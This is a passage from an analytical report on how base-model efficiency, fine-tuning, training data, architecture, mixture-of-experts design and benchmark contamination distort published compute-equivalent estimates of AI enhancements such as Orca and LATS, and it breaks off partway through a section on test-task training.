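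| Benchmark | GPT-3 | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B | Efficiency of LLaMA relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 60.5 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 83.1 | above 7.8 |
| RACE-high (reading exams) | 45.5 | 46.9 | 47.2 | 48.3 | above 7.8 |
| ARC, easy set (science) | 68.8 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 80.0 | above 7.8 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 70.2 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 7.6 |
| ARC, challenge set (science) | 51.4 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 57.8 | 4.8 |
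| MMLU (broad exam) | 43.9 | 35.1 | 46.9 | 57.8 | 4.8 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 78.9 | 76.1 | 79.2 | 82.8 | 4.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.0 | 79.8 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 2.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 58.6 | 2.0 |

The factor is above 4 on seven of the nine benchmarks. Some of the values are uncertain, because the scores are close together and Touvron and colleagues copied GPT-3's scores from earlier publications, which may have used different test conditions. On OpenBookQA, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scores higher than the 13-billion-parameter one. Still, a factor of about 4 is a reasonable summary.

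Several differences between LLaMA-13B and GPT-3 could contribute to the result. LLaMA-13B had 77 training tokens per parameter and GPT-3 had fewer than 2. The models also differ in their activation function, how they encode word order and their mixture of training text. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference matters.

The factor might not apply to ChatGPT, whose base model could be more efficient than GPT-3. LLaMA isn't more efficient than every model of its time. The largest LLaMA took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³. LLaMA scored higher on nearly all the common-sense tests that Touvron and colleagues report for both, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU and LLaMA scored 63.4%. Touvron and colleagues suggest that LLaMA did worse on MMLU because its training data had too few books and academic papers. It had 177 gigabytes of them, while Chinchilla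 and similar models were trained on up to 2 terabytes of books.

### ChatGPT also had fine-tuning

The difference in base models probably inflates the Orca estimate, but ChatGPT's own fine-tuning lowers it. OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT to follow instructions and hold conversations, which improves performance on some tests. Without that fine-tuning, OpenAI would have needed a model with more pretraining compute to match Orca.

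LLaMA gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. In a single experiment, Touvron and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on instructions, and its MMLU score rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. Doubling the compute, from the 33-billion-parameter model to the 65-billion-parameter one, had raised the score by 5.6 points. If that trend continued, the instruction tuning was worth about another doubling of compute.

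The effect varies greatly between tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human demonstrations and ratings. They put it above 3,900 for following instructions and above 130 on three language benchmarks, but found little or no gain on many others.

The right baseline also depends on what counts as the enhancement. If the enhancement is all of Orca's fine-tuning, the baseline should be a model with no fine-tuning, and using ChatGPT makes the estimate too low. If it is only the benefit of learning from detailed explanations, beyond that of ordinary instruction tuning, the baseline should be a tuned model. Davidson and colleagues attribute the gain of 10 to "fine-tuning on LLM outputs", which fits the broader meaning better.

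A third possible error is that ChatGPT's training data might have included some of the test questions, which would raise its score and make Orca's gain look smaller. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) mentions this risk for its own comparisons with ChatGPT, since OpenAI has not disclosed ChatGPT's training data.

### A corrected range

The distortion formula needs one more factor to cover ChatGPT's fine-tuning. If that fine-tuning is worth a factor h, a tie between Orca and ChatGPT implies

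g = h × (C_L/C_S) ÷ (e_S/e_L),

where S is Orca, L is ChatGPT and g is the true gain from Orca's fine-tuning. The table shows the result for three guesses at ChatGPT's compute.

| ChatGPT's compute (FLOP) | Ratio to Orca's compute | Gain if the base models are equally efficient | Gain if LLaMA is 4 times as efficient | Same, if ChatGPT's fine-tuning is worth a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
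| 8 × 10²³ | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 24 | 24 | 6 | 12 |

If LLaMA's advantage over GPT-3 is a factor of 4, and ChatGPT's fine-tuning is ignored, the published range of 4 to 24 becomes 1 to 6. At the low end of the new range, Orca's fine-tuning adds nothing measurable, and LLaMA's advantage accounts for the whole published ratio.

The correction assumes that ChatGPT's base model was as inefficient as GPT-3, however much compute it took. This is plausible if it took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, because the model could then have been similar to GPT-3, but less plausible if it took 2 × 10²⁴. If OpenAI had used that much compute on a model of GPT-3's size, it would have trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens, or 11 per parameter, and much of GPT-3's inefficiency would have disappeared. To use the same compute on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, the model would have needed about 1.1 trillion parameters.

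So the higher ratios probably go with smaller corrections. The true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 24, even before allowing for ChatGPT's fine-tuning. This range includes the figure of 10, but also values small enough to make the fine-tuning unimportant. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had only 7 billion active parameters, even this range could be wrong.

The gain also has limited use in forecasts of the most capable models. Davidson and colleagues point out that this kind of fine-tuning needs a better model as the teacher, so it can't improve the largest existing models, though it can help smaller ones catch up.

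### Comparing Orca with Vicuna

Comparing Orca with Vicuna-13B avoids the problem of different base models. Both are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-13B, so they have the same architecture and pretraining. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. Any reliable difference between the two models' scores must come from the fine-tuning or from how the researchers ran the tests.

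But the two models also had nearly the same training compute, so the ratio is about 1 and doesn't measure the size of the gain. To convert Orca's lead over Vicuna into compute, one would need larger LLaMA models with Vicuna's fine-tuning. Even these would not be enough to confirm a gain of 10, because the largest LLaMA has only 6.7 times Orca's compute. If Orca beat a version of that model with Vicuna's fine-tuning, this would show only that the gain is above 6.7.

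Vicuna's score also can't substitute for the base LLaMA-13B's, because fine-tuning could have raised or lowered it on a given test. If fine-tuning lowered it, Orca's lead over Vicuna would be larger than its lead over the base model. The two models' fine-tuning data also differ in several respects, including the number of examples, the kinds of questions and the use of GPT-4 as a teacher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

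### Imitation models that copy style

Gudibande and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers transfers its abilities or mainly its writing style. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion, using between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. For broad imitation, they combined about 50,000 shared conversations with 27,000 answers from a public dataset and 10,000 examples from online chat groups. For narrow imitation, they had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

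They then had about 70 crowd workers compare the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without saying which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. Vicuna's developers had also used GPT-4 as a judge when they claimed that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

On standard benchmarks, broad imitation brought no improvement. More imitation data did not raise scores on MMLU, Natural Questions or a programming test, and sometimes lowered them, while moving to a larger base model raised them steadily. The scores on Natural Questions, as percentages of correct answers, show how much depends on the fine-tuning data:

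| Model | No fine-tuning | Broad imitation | Narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31%.

These comparisons stay within one model family, so converting them into compute requires no efficiency factor. LLaMA-13B with broad imitation scores lower than LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning, which took about half as much compute to train, so on this test broad imitation lowered the score at least as much as halving the training compute would. Yet the crowd workers' ratings could be mistaken for a near-tie with ChatGPT, in which case the compute ratio would give a gain of about 10, the same as for Orca.

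Narrow imitation looks much better. LLaMA-13B fine-tuned this way scores 27%, which beats the 23.8% that Touvron and colleagues measured for the untuned 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, so the gain would be above 7. But much of that gain may come from learning how to answer rather than from new knowledge. When Touvron and colleagues put five example questions in the prompt, the untuned LLaMA-13B scored 28.1%, slightly higher than the fine-tuned model.

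Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation models copy ChatGPT's style far better than its factual accuracy. Models trained on the most imitation data answered in an authoritative tone 98% of the time, compared with 57% for the untuned LLaMA. When ChatGPT answered with a list, these models also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for LLaMA. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss the factual errors in such answers.

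Davidson and colleagues cite this study and accept that fine-tuning on a teacher's answers may only help with tasks that the fine-tuning data cover. But they are unsure how much this matters, because Orca "seems remarkably general". Their point is somewhat convincing, since Orca's results come from two broad collections of tests rather than ratings of its style.

The two findings are also compatible. Gudibande and colleagues argued that broadly matching ChatGPT would take an enormous imitation dataset, more diverse and of higher quality than those available. Orca's dataset had about 6 billion tokens by the assumptions above, making it about 40 times larger than their largest, and it included detailed explanations.

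Orca might still have gained more in reasoning than in factual knowledge, since Li found that among open models of a given size, later releases scored steadily higher on reasoning-heavy tests but showed no measurable improvement in knowledge of obscure facts. A tie on AGIEval and BIG-Bench Hard is therefore weak evidence of a tie on something like Natural Questions. But even if Orca's abilities are as general as they seem and the tie with ChatGPT is real, LLaMA's pretraining could still account for much of it.

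### LATS and the count of two

The estimate for LATS should probably be added to the two that Davidson and colleagues count as comparing different families.

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes LATS, a method in which a model writes several solutions to a programming problem, runs them on model-written tests, and uses the results to decide which solutions to improve. The program tried five solutions in each of eight rounds, then submitted the best one for the real test. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 83.8%, slightly more than GPT-4's 80.1% with basic prompting. This result is the source of the gain above 10.

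The estimate passes the check that the question-answering estimate for Toolformer failed. With chain-of-thought prompting alone, GPT-3.5 solved only 46.9%, so LATS must account for at least part of the ratio. But OpenAI has not disclosed anything showing that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ only in size and amount of training.

The shared GPT name is poor evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are similar models. Li compared OpenAI's later GPT-5 models by checking how often two models give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. Models that share weights often do, while independently trained models almost never do. By this test, the successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 look like separately trained models, although each comparison rests on only 11 to 48 questions that both models got wrong. The result shows that one product line can contain quite different models, but not how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5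 and GPT-4.

The compute ratio for LATS is uncertain too. Davidson and colleagues use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which is consistent with Epoch AI including the original GPT-4 among the models known to have taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. For GPT-3.5, they use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit they assumed in the Orca estimate, where the midpoint was about 8 × 10²³. Using the midpoint for LATS would raise its ratio from 10 to about 25, and using the upper limit for Orca would raise its ratio from 10 to 24.

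An error in GPT-3.5's compute therefore moves the two estimates in opposite directions. If GPT-3.5 took only as much compute as Orca, the Orca ratio falls to 1 and the LATS ratio rises to more than 200. If both estimates used the same figure for GPT-3.5, the product of the two ratios would always be GPT-4's compute divided by Orca's, or about 240. The error would then cancel in their geometric mean, as Davidson and colleagues hope errors will in aggregate. They published a value of 10 for each ratio, which gives a product of only 100, because they used a different GPT-3.5 figure in each estimate.

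They also give a second estimate for LATS, a gain of about 400 on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, a difference they equated with ten times the compute. LATS scored 39 points higher than a simpler agent, so the gain was 10^(39/15) ≈ 400. They call this very uncertain because it relies on a line through two points. The two models may also belong to different families, and the exponent magnifies any error in the compute ratio. If the ratio were 25 instead of 10, the gain would be above 4,000.

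On HotpotQA, Zhou and colleagues gave LATS feedback on whether each answer was correct and allowed it up to 50 attempts per question. Some of the 39 points may therefore come from repeatedly guessing and checking against the right answer, which has no equivalent in pretraining compute.

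## How much can training data and architecture change the compute a model needs?

The efficiency factor of about 4 comes from comparing LLaMA with GPT-3, two families that differ in data, architecture and training. Researchers who train their own models can change one of these at a time and measure its effect on the compute a model needs. Few can afford to do this anywhere near the scale of GPT-3, so the results that best isolate each effect come from very small models.

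### Seven years of data crossed with seven years of recipes

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and J. Han published an experiment that separates the effect of training data from that of everything else. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a public model recipe (an architecture with its training settings) and a public corpus (a collection of training text). The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora run from OpenWebText, which holds web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model. Patel and Han then crossed the two lists, so they also trained the 2019 recipe on the 2025 corpus and the 2025 recipe on the 2019 corpus.

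All runs used GPT-2's tokenizer and the same context length, with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, Patel and Han tried several model sizes to find the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. This avoids the undertraining that distorts comparisons with GPT-3. They couldn't rank the models by loss because each corpus is a different text to predict, so they scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

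The multipliers measure how much compute a newer version saves over the 2019 baseline. Each compares the baseline's budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP with the smallest budget at which the newer version reached the same score.

| What changes from 2019 to 2025 | Compute saved at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus only | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Recipe only | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both | about 15x | 1.57x |

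The factor of 15 comes from compounding the published yearly figure over six years (1.57⁶ ≈ 15). On a logarithmic scale, the corpus contributes nearly twice as much as the recipe.

### Why 12 and 3.7 do not make 44

If the two gains multiplied, changing both would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44. That is well outside the error range for the joint yearly gain, 1.49 to 1.65, which compounds to between 11 and 20 over six years. Yet Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. They base this on scores for all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Adding one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus to the average score explains 88% of the variance in those scores.

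Both results can be true, because adding points to a score is not the same as multiplying compute. Suppose the baseline scores 40 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 35 at 10¹⁸. A new corpus adds 10 points at the larger budget and 5 at the smaller, while a new recipe adds 5 and 0, respectively. Assume also that the two effects on the score add exactly and that scores move in a straight line between the two budgets.

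- With the new corpus alone, the model scores 50 at 10¹⁹ and 40 at 10¹⁸, so it saves a factor of 10.
- With the new recipe alone, it scores 45 and 35, and reaches 40 halfway between, so it saves a factor of 3.2.
- With both, it scores 55 and 40, so it saves a factor of 10 again, not 32.

The combined version has to match the baseline from a much smaller budget, where the new recipe no longer helps.

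It isn't clear that this is what happened in the experiment. The 12% of variance that the additive effects don't explain includes both real interactions and noise, which can't be separated because Patel and Han ran each cell of the grid only once. The joint multiplier also depends on one corner of the grid, the newest recipe with the newest corpus, which could behave differently from the average cell. Still, the measured efficiency factor between a 2019 family and a 2025 family at this scale is about 15, and multiplying the separate figures would overstate it threefold.

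### How much of the gain comes from better text?

Patel and Han list several reasons for caution about their recipe multipliers. They tuned little besides the learning rate, so they expect the multipliers to be less certain than the error bars suggest. GPT-NeoX's recipe beat GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets but lost to it at the largest. The results also depend on the test, and different data would have done better on a test of programming. The Pile, a corpus that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES tests none of those things.

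The scale of these runs matters more, because GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of them. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less in big models because they have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text. Strict filtering can also leave too little text for a large run, so the developer has to train on the same text more than once.

A simple calculation suggests, however, that the experiment was too small to measure the benefit of newer corpora being far bigger than OpenWebText. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so the experiment did not need to repeat any data. A run of 10²¹ FLOP would use about 58 billion tokens and would have to go through OpenWebText more than six times.

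Experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP probably also underestimate how much recipes reduce the compute a model needs. Patel and Han argue that much of the work on model design has gone into making large training runs possible at all, for instance by keeping them stable. Runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP rarely have the problems that this work solves.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a blog post by one of the researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argues against crediting data with most of the progress. It cites replications of GPT-2 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He matched the largest GPT-2 on the HellaSwag benchmark with under 30 billion tokens of a newer corpus, compared with perhaps 100 billion for the original. For the smallest GPT-2, he needed about a tenth as many tokens. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, while Karpathy used fresh text.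 The post therefore estimates the benefit of better text at a factor of 2 to 4 for a fixed corpus size, and attributes the rest of the saving to how developers used the text.

That objection is weaker against the factor of 12, because Patel and Han chose the amount of text separately for every combination. But their corpora also differ in how closely they resemble the benchmark questions, and a closer resemblance can raise a model's score without making the model better in general.

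The same post reports a much larger gain from recipes. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors race to train a model of GPT-2's smallest size to a fixed loss on a fixed corpus. The compute needed has fallen by about 1.6x a year from a GPT-2-style starting point, or roughly 30-fold from 2019 to 2026, compared with the factor of 3.7 that Patel and Han found over six years. Some of the speedrun tricks suit only that loss target and model size, and the competition's founder doubts that all of them would work at larger scales. The compute figures are also estimates that AI models made from the competition's logs. Even so, recipes alone can produce an efficiency factor far above 3.7 if someone tunes one model's recipe hard enough for the exact comparison being made.

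### Different corpora under one recipe

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) ran a larger controlled comparison in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. They trained the same transformer design on nine corpora, in four sizes from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, with the same tokenizer and training settings. The main runs used 300 billion tokens each. At the largest size, each run required about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, 300 times the biggest budget in the Patel experiment.

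Models trained on two recent filtered web corpora, Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM, had the highest average scores across 11 benchmarks at every size, and those trained on the Pile were near the bottom. The gaps between corpora widened as the models grew, so there was no sign that data quality stops mattering by 1.7 billion parameters. The compute saved by using better data didn't necessarily grow too, because very small models score close to chance on some of the tests, which narrows the differences between their scores.

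The ranking changed somewhat with model size. MixtureVitae, a corpus with a lot of mathematics, code and instruction-like text, was near the bottom at 0.13 billion parameters and in the middle group at 1.7 billion. Nearly all of its late improvement came from two benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. An efficiency factor measured only on the smallest models would have ranked this corpus too low at 1.7 billion.

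To check their training settings, Nezhurina and colleagues also compared their own models with 1.7-billion-parameter models from Hugging Face that had learned from the same two corpora. Their four average scores, in percent, form a small version of the Patel grid:

| Corpus | Hugging Face recipe | open-sci-ref recipe |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (older web text) | 50.6 | 54.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu (filtered for educational value) | 54.1 | 56.7 |

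The better corpus adds 3.5 points under the Hugging Face recipe, and the better recipe adds 4.2 points on C4 despite using 14% less compute. Together they add 6.1 points, less than the 7.7-point sum of the two gains. With only one model for each combination of corpus and recipe, differences of a point or two could be noise. But the recipe matters at least as much as the corpus here, unlike in the Patel experiment, and both recipes use modern transformers of the same size.

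These points can't be converted into a compute multiplier without a curve of score against compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises earlier evidence that can. In a large 2024 study of training corpora, most of the older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of each other in compute efficiency, at budgets between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP. In the same study, the makers of DCLM claimed a factor of 10 for their own corpus. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also cites Patel and Han as a sign that the newest corpora could have a larger effect.

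Comparisons with outside models gave bigger ratios. The 1.7-billion-parameter model that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC-HQ matched SmolLM2, a Hugging Face model of the same size, with about one-eleventh of the compute. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu beat EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual model, with a thirteenth of the compute. Nezhurina and colleagues stress that these comparisons are uncontrolled. The ratios also look large partly because model size is fixed. Once a small model has trained on a trillion tokens, each further token helps very little, so making up for a small disadvantage takes a great many more. The ratios would probably be smaller if the developers could also have enlarged the model.

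Better data could also raise the level a model eventually reaches, instead of only speeding up learning. *Advancement or Acceleration* (2026) draws this distinction in a mathematical model of data curation and tests it on language models of up to 1.1 billion parameters. If no amount of compute would let a model trained on the worse corpus reach the higher score, the efficiency factor has no finite value. If curation only speeds up learning, a finite factor exists, but it can still change with the compute budget.

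### Architecture and training settings

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* takes the opposite approach to Patel and Han by holding the corpus fixed and changing the architecture and training settings. Because the corpus is fixed, the models can be compared by their loss. The researchers started with a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. After each replacement, they retuned the learning rate and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

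| Modern choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each block of a layer | Rescaling it afterwards | 1.87x |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Cosine decay of the learning rate | Other common schedules | under 1.05x |

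None of these factors reaches 2. When the researchers reverted four components together (all but the optimiser, AdamW), efficiency fell by only 1.33x, compared with the 3.55x predicted from the separate results. They suggest that an old component works worse in a modern model than it did in the model designed around it. Measuring a component's value by removing it can therefore exaggerate that value. The joint figure is itself uncertain by a factor of 2, since estimating it from individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7x.

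The large gains come from changes that help more as compute grows. In the researchers' fits, the reducible part of the loss (the part that more training can still remove) falls as C^−0.093 for the modern transformer, C^−0.089 for the version with older components and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is the model's training compute. At equal loss, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the modern transformer's therefore grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is now the LSTM's compute, so the ratio nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

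The researchers extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for leading models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 over LSTMs:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better split between parameters and tokens | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else, including about 2x for mixture-of-experts models | 2.6x | 12% |

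The top two rows depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, which helps explain why the total is so far above the 7.9 measured in small models.

The total is very uncertain because it extrapolates from very small models across several orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at its measured value, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as about 36,000. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930. The researchers found very little guidance on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more reliable, since it held under the alternative assumptions they tried.

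### What undertraining cost GPT-3

The row about parameters and tokens applies directly to the published comparisons. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on bigger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to calculate how much more compute a model needs when developers follow that advice.

The same formula, applied to GPT-3's actual size and token count, predicts a loss that a compute-optimal model would reach with about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used. LLaMA-13B is almost exactly compute-optimal by this formula, so the split of compute between model size and training tokens would alone make it three times as efficient as GPT-3, which is most of the observed factor of about 4.

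The formula also lowers the Toolformer estimate. GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 both come out close to optimal, but the largest GPT-3 is badly undertrained. Toolformer's comparison with GPT-3 gave a bound of above 20, and removing that factor of 3 lowers it to above 7. These corrections are rough, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained on other data, but they require only published parameter and token counts.

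### The gain depends on the reference

When a gain grows with compute, the apparent rate of progress depends on the older method chosen for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, all of one design, that developers train with more compute each year. Their gain over dense transformers (the ordinary kind) stays at a factor of 2, so by that comparison there is no progress in efficiency. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, although nobody has invented anything, because that gain increases with compute and developers use more compute each year.

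### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the architectural differences described so far are small or occur in models that nobody builds any more. Mixture-of-experts models are a current exception. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the largest block in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters include all the experts, while its active parameters include only the experts in use.

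*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model, Ling-mini-beta, has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion for each token. It selects 12 of 384 experts for each token and also uses one that is always on. The dense model uses all 6.1 billion of its parameters for each token. By the end of training, the models' losses differed by less than 0.01. Across 34 benchmarks, the mixture-of-experts model averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0.

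Which model looks more efficient depends on whether we count active or total parameters. With active parameters, the formula 6ND gives 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for Ling-mini-beta and 3.7 × 10²² for the dense model, so the mixture-of-experts model did as well with a seventh of the compute. With total parameters, it would appear to have used almost three times as much compute as the dense model. Training compute depends on active parameters because idle experts perform no operations, while total parameters determine how much memory the model needs. A forecaster who knows only the total parameter count of such a model could overestimate its training compute by a factor of 20.

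The two models' scores differ widely on some of the tests in the average. The dense model scored 48.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, one of the two test collections used for the Orca estimate, and Ling-mini-beta scored 35.7. On HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, Ling-mini-beta led by 51.8 to 35.4. On BIG-Bench Hard alone, Ling-mini-beta's efficiency factor would be below 7.

In a separate set of over 300 training runs, Tian and colleagues found that the advantage grows as the share of active experts falls and as the compute budget rises. An earlier study had concluded that the advantage fades in large models, but it trained every model on the same amount of text. Tian and colleagues think this left its mixture-of-experts models undertrained, because such models do best with fewer active parameters and more tokens. In theory, the advantage need not keep growing with scale. *Generalization and Scaling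 Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses when extra experts mainly change the constant in a scaling law and not its exponent, in which case the advantage would be about the same at every scale.

Much of the factor of 7 depends on letting the mixture-of-experts model have more total parameters than the dense one. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of model with the same total parameters and the same compute. At about 2 billion parameters, a mixture-of-experts model with 20% of its parameters active predicted text slightly better than the dense model and slightly worse than a dense model with 1.8 times the compute. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a compute gain of about 1.4 times. At 7 billion parameters, a mixture-of-experts model beat a dense model with 1.9 times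 its compute in every category of benchmark, so the gain by that measure is above 1.9 times. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) also finds that mixture-of-experts models can outperform dense ones when total parameters are limited.

With equal compute, a mixture-of-experts model trains on more text than a dense model because it uses less compute per token. In the 2-billion-parameter comparison, it needed 4.6 times as much text. When Li and colleagues repeated a smaller amount of text instead, the mixture-of-experts model still beat the dense model at equal compute, but the repetition hurt its scores on tests of knowledge. So the efficiency factor between dense and mixture-of-experts families could be 1.4 or 7 at similar scales, depending on whether the comparison holds total parameters or the amount of text constant, and on how many experts are active.

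### How large the factor can be, and whether it holds for large models

It would not be unusual for two dense transformer families from the same period, both trained sensibly, to differ by a factor of 2 to 4 in either direction in the compute they need. Differences in training data alone can account for a factor of 3. For families six years apart, the best direct measurement is a factor of about 15. A recent mixture-of-experts family could plausibly differ from an older dense one by a factor of 10 or more, even if they are less than six years apart. Multiplying all the separate gains would give much higher numbers, but in both experiments that tested combinations, the joint gain was about a third of the product.

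These factors are as large as many of the gains researchers want to measure. Davidson and colleagues report figures between 5 and 30 for most individual enhancements, so an ordinary difference between families could account for much of such a gain, and a difference of several years could account for all of it.

Comparing LLaMA with GPT-3 gives a rough test of whether the small-scale rates hold in larger models. The two appeared about three years apart, so at the joint rate of 1.57x a year from the Patel experiment, better data and recipes should make LLaMA almost 4 times as efficient as GPT-3. That rate excludes undertraining, which adds another factor of 3, so the total should be near 12. The observed factor is about 4, which leaves only about 1.3 for better data and recipes. The test is weak because the observed factor ranges from 2 to above 7.8 across benchmarks, and OpenAI's private corpus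 may have been better than the public ones of 2020. Still, it gives no support for assuming that gains measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP persist in full at 10²³.

The direction of the error probably depends on the type of change. Small adjustments to a transformer seem to help about as much as compute grows, at least over the range tested. The advantage of mixture-of-experts models seems to grow with compute, so small experiments would understate it. The evidence on data conflicts. Larger models may be less harmed by poor text, but they also need far more text than older corpora contain.

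## Can training aimed at a benchmark pass for extra compute?

Yes, and the effect can be as large as some of the gains researchers report. A model that has practised multiple-choice questions will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that hasn't, and a compute-equivalent estimate expresses the difference as a multiple of training compute.

### Better text, practice and leaked answers

General data quality, which the corpus experiments tried to measure, helps with most tasks. A model family trained on better text does need less compute, but the saving should be attributed to the family rather than to the enhancement under study.

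Test-task training means training on data that resemble a benchmark's tasks, without using its test questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) treats this as legitimate and gives several examples. The developers of Qwen 1.5 included instruction data, such as questions with model answers, in pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixture of training text by testing candidate mixtures on benchmarks, which can favour test-like text even if nobody adds exam questions on purpose. Test-task training raises scores on tests of the same kind, but not necessarily on others.

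Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, raises the score only on the leaked questions. Suppose a model can answer half the questions on a test and has memorised the answers to a random tenth of the test. It will score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. On MMLU, where doubling LLaMA's compute added 5.6 points, those 5 extra points would look like the effect of nearly doubling the compute.

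Practice and leaked answers both raise a model family's efficiency factor on the affected benchmark, so they inflate the reported gain if they help the small enhanced model more than the model it is compared with.

Developers can screen their training data for leaked questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a set of 1,535 tasks for training models to use the command line. The researchers compared every task with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A check like this can catch contamination, but it doesn't remove test-task training, because the data is meant to give models practice at command-line work.

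### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of test-task training on 56 base models, meaning models without fine-tuning after pretraining. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and all had published token counts, so the researchers could calculate compute as 6ND. They split the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about that time onwards begin to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. Then they fitted

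A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × R + r,

where A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing, and c marks the compute at which models start to do better than guessing. R is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

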